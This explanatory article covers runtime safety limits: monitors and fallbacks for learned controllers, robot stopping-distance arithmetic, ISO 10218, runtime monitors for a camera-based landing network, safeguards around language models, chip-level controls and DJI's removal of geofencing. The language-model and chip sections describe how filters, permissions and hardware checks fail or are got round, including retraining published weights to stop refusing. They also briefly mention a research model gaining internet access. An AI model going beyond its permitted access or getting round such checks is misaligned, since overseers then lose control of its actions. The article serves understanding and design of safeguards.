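The learned controller can then be wrong without endangering anyone, provided that the monitor, the switch and the fallback all work. Nesti and colleagues run everything on one computer but divide it with a hypervisor, a program that separates two sets of software. The neural network runs under Linux on one side. The monitor and the fallback run on the other, which also reads the sensors and drives the motors, so a crash or an intruder on the Linux side should not reach them. The switch can also act when the network's output arrives too late. This is useful because neural networks take a variable time to respond.

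The monitor has to act while the fallback controller can still recover the system. A fallback might rescue a pendulum that leans by 10 degrees but not one that leans by 40. Control engineers call the set of recoverable states the region of attraction, and the learned controller must keep the system inside the part they can certify. If their estimate is too cautious, the monitor interrupts the controller when there is no danger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) reduces these unnecessary interruptions for mobile robots by preparing several fallbacks and calculating which states each can recover from under current conditions. The robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately injected faults.

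*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as separating capability from authority. The learned controller may do the job much better than the fallback, but it controls the machine only while the monitor allows it.

A second copy of the learned controller would be a poor substitute for a simple fallback, because two copies of one network will misread the same scene in the same way. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to such shared design faults. A fallback protects against them by using a different method or a different kind of sensor.

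Run-time assurance has its own weak points. A monitor with a faulty sensor will let dangerous actions through, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable. The method also needs a safe state to fall back to. Fraunhofer's *Narrow frame provides safety* gives the example of an automated car that leaves its operational design domain, drives to a nearby roadside car park and waits, but this works only if there is a car park nearby.

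### How fast a mobile robot may go

Suppose a learned controller steers a robot through a warehouse. A laser scanner looks ahead, and the fallback is to brake. The robot travels on for a reaction time *t* before the brakes act, then slows at a constant rate *a*, so from speed *v* its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

Suppose a robot takes 0.3 seconds to start braking and then decelerates at 1.5 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, it travels 0.45 m before braking and 0.75 m while braking, for a total of 1.2 m. At 2.0 m/s, it travels 0.6 m and 1.33 m, for a total of 1.93 m. Increasing the speed by a third increases the stopping distance by about 60%, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

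If the scanner detects obstacles only up to 1.5 m ahead, the robot must be able to stop within 1.5 m. Setting *d* to 1.5 and solving for *v* gives a maximum speed of about 1.72 m/s. Managers with a backlog of orders may want 2.0 m/s, which is 16% faster, but the backlog does not shorten the stopping distance. To run at that speed, they could buy a scanner with a range of 1.93 m, or fit brakes that slow the robot at 2.2 m/s² if the load will not topple. Otherwise the limit stays at 1.72 m/s, which the monitor can enforce with a simple calculation.

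If a wet floor halves the braking to 0.75 m/s², the maximum safe speed falls to 1.29 m/s. The formula assumes that the obstacle stands still. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version for robots that share a workspace with people. It adds the distance a person walks before the robot stops, at the 1.6 m/s that a safety standard assumes, and an allowance for measurement error. Even without that allowance, a person walking towards the warehouse robot lowers its maximum safe speed from 1.72 to about 0.64 m/s.

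The calculation is harder for machines that cannot simply brake, such as humanoid robots, which have to keep their balance while they stop. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid's stopping time depends on the policy that keeps it balanced and on where it is in its stride. Engineers can use the longest stopping time they have observed in the formula, but they have no certified value to use instead.

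### The 2025 robot standard

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers the finished workplace, including minimum separation distances. Both parts replaced editions from 2011. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 used to require only a few safety functions and now requires more than 20.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the two editions. The new edition describes software limits on a robot's movement in more detail and adds functions that limit its stopping time and stopping distance, the quantities in the warehouse example. It also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because a robot that is safe moving foam may be dangerous holding a knife.

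The standard allows software to enforce a safety limit if the software is reliable enough. Class I robots have a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 250 mm per second. All others are Class II, and their safety functions generally have to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, an operator would need three million hours without a dangerous failure to show this from experience alone, so engineers calculate the expected failure rate from the system's design and the failure rates of its parts. They can do this for a small monitor but could hardly do it for a large neural network.

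The 2025 edition also calls for a checksum to reveal tampering with safety settings. The checksum is a short code calculated from all the settings. If somebody raises the maximum speed from 1.5 to 2.0 m/s, the code changes, and an inspector with a record of the approved code can see that something is different. The changed code is roughly the software equivalent of a broken seal. The checksum does not help if nobody compares the codes, or if the person who changed the speed also updates the record. Another new section requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats and protect against those that could make the robot unsafe.

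Coverage of mobile robots is unclear. Hartmann and colleagues list applications with mobile platforms among the exclusions from Part 1, but also report that its definition of an industrial robot now includes mobile platforms that carry an arm. iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2025) gives the official scope, which excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. A delivery robot on a pavement therefore falls outside the standard, even though it has the same stopping-distance problem.

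Production pressure affects these limits too. In a survey that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% of German firms that install robots said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. Their own study shows a legitimate way to respond. Each robot arm has a protective zone and stops whenever somebody enters it. A larger zone lets the arm move faster but causes more stops as people walk past, while a smaller one requires a slower arm or harder braking. The researchers used a camera to record where people walked over several shifts, then chose the zone that would lose the least time.

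In one workplace the distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity rose by 9% on average across two workplaces. Confidentiality agreements keep most of the data private, so outsiders cannot check the gain. The camera only informed a proposal that a safety engineer had to review, so a tracking error could not by itself make the robot unsafe. The researchers found no customers beyond the first two, partly because firms did not want to reopen a safety assessment they had already passed. This reluctance discourages firms from loosening a limit casually, but it can also keep a poor limit in place.

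### When the limit is "inputs like the training data"

The warehouse monitor is simple because the scanner and the limit both use metres. A learned system has a further limit because it works reliably only on inputs similar to those it learned from, and no instrument measures that similarity.

Writing the limit down in advance is also difficult. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that engineers can often give a range for each condition, such as altitude or speed, but can hardly specify how the conditions combine when they depend on something like the weather. They propose building the operational design domain from recorded data instead. A new condition counts as inside the domain if it lies close enough to the recorded ones. They avoided using a neural network to judge closeness because it would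 need training, checking and even an operational design domain of its own.

A monitor usually cannot wait to see whether the system was right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, explains that the correct answer is often unavailable while a system is in service. Engineers therefore watch for changes in the system's inputs or predictions, but these changes do not necessarily mean more errors.

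Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well such monitors work for aircraft that land by camera. They tested a neural network that locates the runway in an image, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had not seen. By a strict standard, it made an error on about 20% of the images. They added three monitors. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the approved landing approach. Another checked whether the image's brightness, colour saturation and amount of detail were typical of the training images. The third compared values inside the network with those it had produced for correct answers in training.

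The first three columns of figures are shares of all images. The last follows from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
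| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do it. The network was wrong on only 24% of the rejected images, compared with the 20% expected if images were rejected at random. It was still wrong on about 18% of the images the monitors accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is not yet good enough for safety-critical use.

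In the heaviest artificial fog the researchers added, the image monitor rejected about 95% of the images, although the network was still right on 71%. This is much as the monitor's design would suggest, because it detects unfamiliar images, and the network can still get some of those right.

These figures slightly understate what such monitors can do. The position check is supposed to reject images from outside the approved approach, even when the network is right. The study also used simple methods and judged each image separately, whereas a real aircraft could compare successive images. Even so, a monitor that unnecessarily rejects nearly a third of all images would put its operators under constant pressure to loosen it.

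### Limits around a language model

A language model's operating limits are even harder to state, and developers use the word "safeguard" for measures that work in very different ways. Suppose a company lets a model use its customer records to answer questions but never wants it to delete a record.

The developer can train the model to refuse deletion requests. This makes a deletion unlikely but does not set a limit, because the model can still attempt one, and an unusually worded request may lead it to do so.

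A filter is a separate program that inspects requests or answers and blocks some of them. The model cannot overrule it, so the filter does enforce a limit. But most language filters are themselves trained models, so, like the monitors on the landing system, they make errors in both directions, missing some harmful requests and blocking some harmless ones.

Permissions work outside the model. If a company gives the model a read-only database account, the database will reject every delete command, whatever the model writes. A network control can likewise block traffic to all but a few approved addresses. These are software limits, but an administrator can test them by trying the forbidden action. They fail when they are misconfigured or the surrounding software has a flaw, as when one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access in September 2026. They also don't restrict the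 purpose of a permitted action, so an account that is allowed to send email can be used to send fraudulent email.

Whoever controls the computers can cut the power or unplug the network cable. Either step stops whatever the model is doing on those machines, but it also cuts off every legitimate customer, so it suits emergencies better than daily use. It doesn't affect copies running elsewhere. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable computers can run it without the developer's filters and permissions, and can retrain it to stop refusing.

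Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single safeguard can be enough for a model that acts in the world, because the facts a safeguard needs become available at different times. Their example is a care robot that a language model directs to visit three rooms. Before the robot sets off, a program can check the plan against the rules, such as not disturbing residents during rest periods. Only sensors can then show that one of the rooms is closed for a medical procedure. A controller can check that the robot is going slowly enough for a dim corridor only while the robot is moving.

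As evidence, they cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, with much worse results for actions than for text. The scores are consistent with their argument, but they acknowledge that this is not proof, since weak safeguards at any layer could produce the same scores. Their claim that at least three layers are necessary is partly a matter of definition, because they would count one program that checks at three different times as three layers. The practical advice is sound either way, because a filter that checks the instruction "go to Room 15" cannot detect that the room closed five minutes ago.

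### Limits built into AI chips

Some researchers and legislators want to build limits into the chips that train and run large models. A developer can revise its own safety policy, but a limit in the chip would bind every buyer, including companies that have no safety policy.

A chip can enforce limits on what it can measure, which in principle includes how much calculation it performs, how many other chips it exchanges data with, whether its owner holds a current licence, and roughly where it is. It could hardly be used to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, because a model uses the same kinds of multiplication to find a software flaw for a defender as for an attacker. Chip limits therefore suit export controls and caps on very large training runs much better than rules about how a model behaves.

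Location is the easiest of these to check. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that can be answered only with a secret key stored inside that chip, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. A smuggler could still extract the key and use it to reply from a computer in the permitted country. Keeping the chip offline would also defeat the check unless the chip stops working without regular approval, but then a network fault could shut down a lawful data centre.

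At the start of 2026 such limits were mostly still proposals. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was developing optional software that could help data-centre operators locate their own chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips, had not become law. Some chips could already produce signed proof of which firmware they were running, one of the parts a stronger system would need. Designs for expiring licences and caps on training existed but were far from routine use.

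In a discouraging precedent from gaming hardware, Nvidia sold a graphics card in 2021 that slowed down when it detected cryptocurrency mining, so that more cards would reach gamers. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) that removed the restriction in some set-ups. Independent programmers later defeated the restriction on other cards in the range. The limit applied to the chip's task and depended on firmware and drivers as well as silicon, so it had some of the weaknesses of software.

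The strongest objection to mechanisms that can disable chips remotely is that an attacker might use one stolen key to stop thousands of chips in hospitals and banks. Nvidia's security chief made this argument against built-in kill switches in August 2025. A location check that cannot disable chips carries much less of this risk, but it also provides weaker enforcement.

Checking a chip's location raises fewer privacy concerns than checking its workload. Reporting which country a chip is in reveals little, but checking what a customer is training could expose trade secrets or personal data. Designers could have the chip report only whether a total is above or below a threshold, though the customer would still have to trust the chip to report nothing else. New circuits also take years to design and would not restrict chips already in use. Foreign buyers may prefer a rival's chip without the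 restriction, which gives the manufacturer a commercial reason to resist it. If the rival's chip is nearly as good, the limit is also less effective.

### DJI withdraws a limit

In January 2025, the Chinese company DJI, a leading drone maker, showed how a vendor can remove a software limit from machines it has already sold. Its drones used geofencing, which combines satellite positioning with a map of restricted areas. Fortune (2015) reported that a drone would not enter restricted airspace, and that DJI would send a "mandatory" update of the system to its drones in the United States and Europe. A pilot with permission to fly in a no-fly zone had to apply to DJI and wait for an unlocking licence.

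From 13 January 2025, DJI (2025) replaced these zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the flight app warns the pilot but no longer blocks the flight. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* lists airports, power plants, emergency zones and the White House among the places affected. Pilots had to connect to the internet and click "Update" to receive the change. The update turned an enforced limit into an advisory one on most of DJI's consumer and business models, without any change to the hardware.

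DJI gave practical reasons. Pilots with instant FAA approval still had to wait for DJI's staff, which delayed emergency services as well as businesses. The old map also did not always match the FAA's. DJI added that regulators had never required geofencing and that they hold the operator responsible for flying legally. Regulators do require many drones to broadcast an identifying signal, called Remote ID, which helps the authorities trace a pilot.

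These are good arguments for faster unlocking and a better map, but weaker ones for ending the block. The same update brought in the FAA's own data, which DJI could have used to keep blocking flights. Remote ID helps the police find a pilot but does not keep the drone away from an aircraft. DJI also said that the system had always been for education, not enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with its blocking of flights into restricted areas. It reported no evidence of greater risk after similar changes in Europe in 2024, but gave no figures.

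Hardware could not have replaced DJI's geofence, because a mechanical part cannot detect an airport's location. The geofence lacked the legal protection that a nuclear plant's licensed limits have. No authority had made it a condition of selling or flying DJI's drones, so DJI could withdraw it on its own.

### What software does better

Software is easy to change, which let DJI weaken a limit but also lets companies repair one. Waymo corrected its school-bus fault across the fleet in under two weeks, whereas fitting hardware interlocks to the Therac-25 took years. Much of that delay came from arguments over what to fit, but engineers would still have had to visit each machine.

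Software can also set finer limits. A fixed mechanical cap has to suit the worst conditions the machine will meet. For the warehouse robot, that is a person walking towards it, so the cap would be 0.64 m/s everywhere. Software could allow 1.72 m/s in empty aisles and slow the robot only when somebody is near. On a 60 m trip with people nearby for 6 m, the robot would take about 41 seconds instead of 94, ignoring the time spent changing speed.

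Bajrami and colleagues report that, in research on robot arms, a controller that continually recalculated its safety zone cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone. That result assumed near-perfect tracking of the person. In their own factory trials, which used a method that did not change the robot's controller, the gain was only 9%. Even a modest gain can help keep a limit in place, because workers have a strong reason to disable a crude restriction that halves their output and much less reason to tamper with one that slows them only when someone is in the way.

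Designers can use both kinds of limit on the same machine. The warehouse robot's software could set its speed from moment to moment, while its gearing prevents it from going faster than 2 m/s. If an update or a hacker then removed the software limit, the robot could exceed its safe speed of 1.72 m/s on a clear, dry floor by at most 16%. With a person walking towards it, however, it could be going at three times the safe speed. The gearing would therefore reduce the harm from a software failure, but the robot would still need the software limit.
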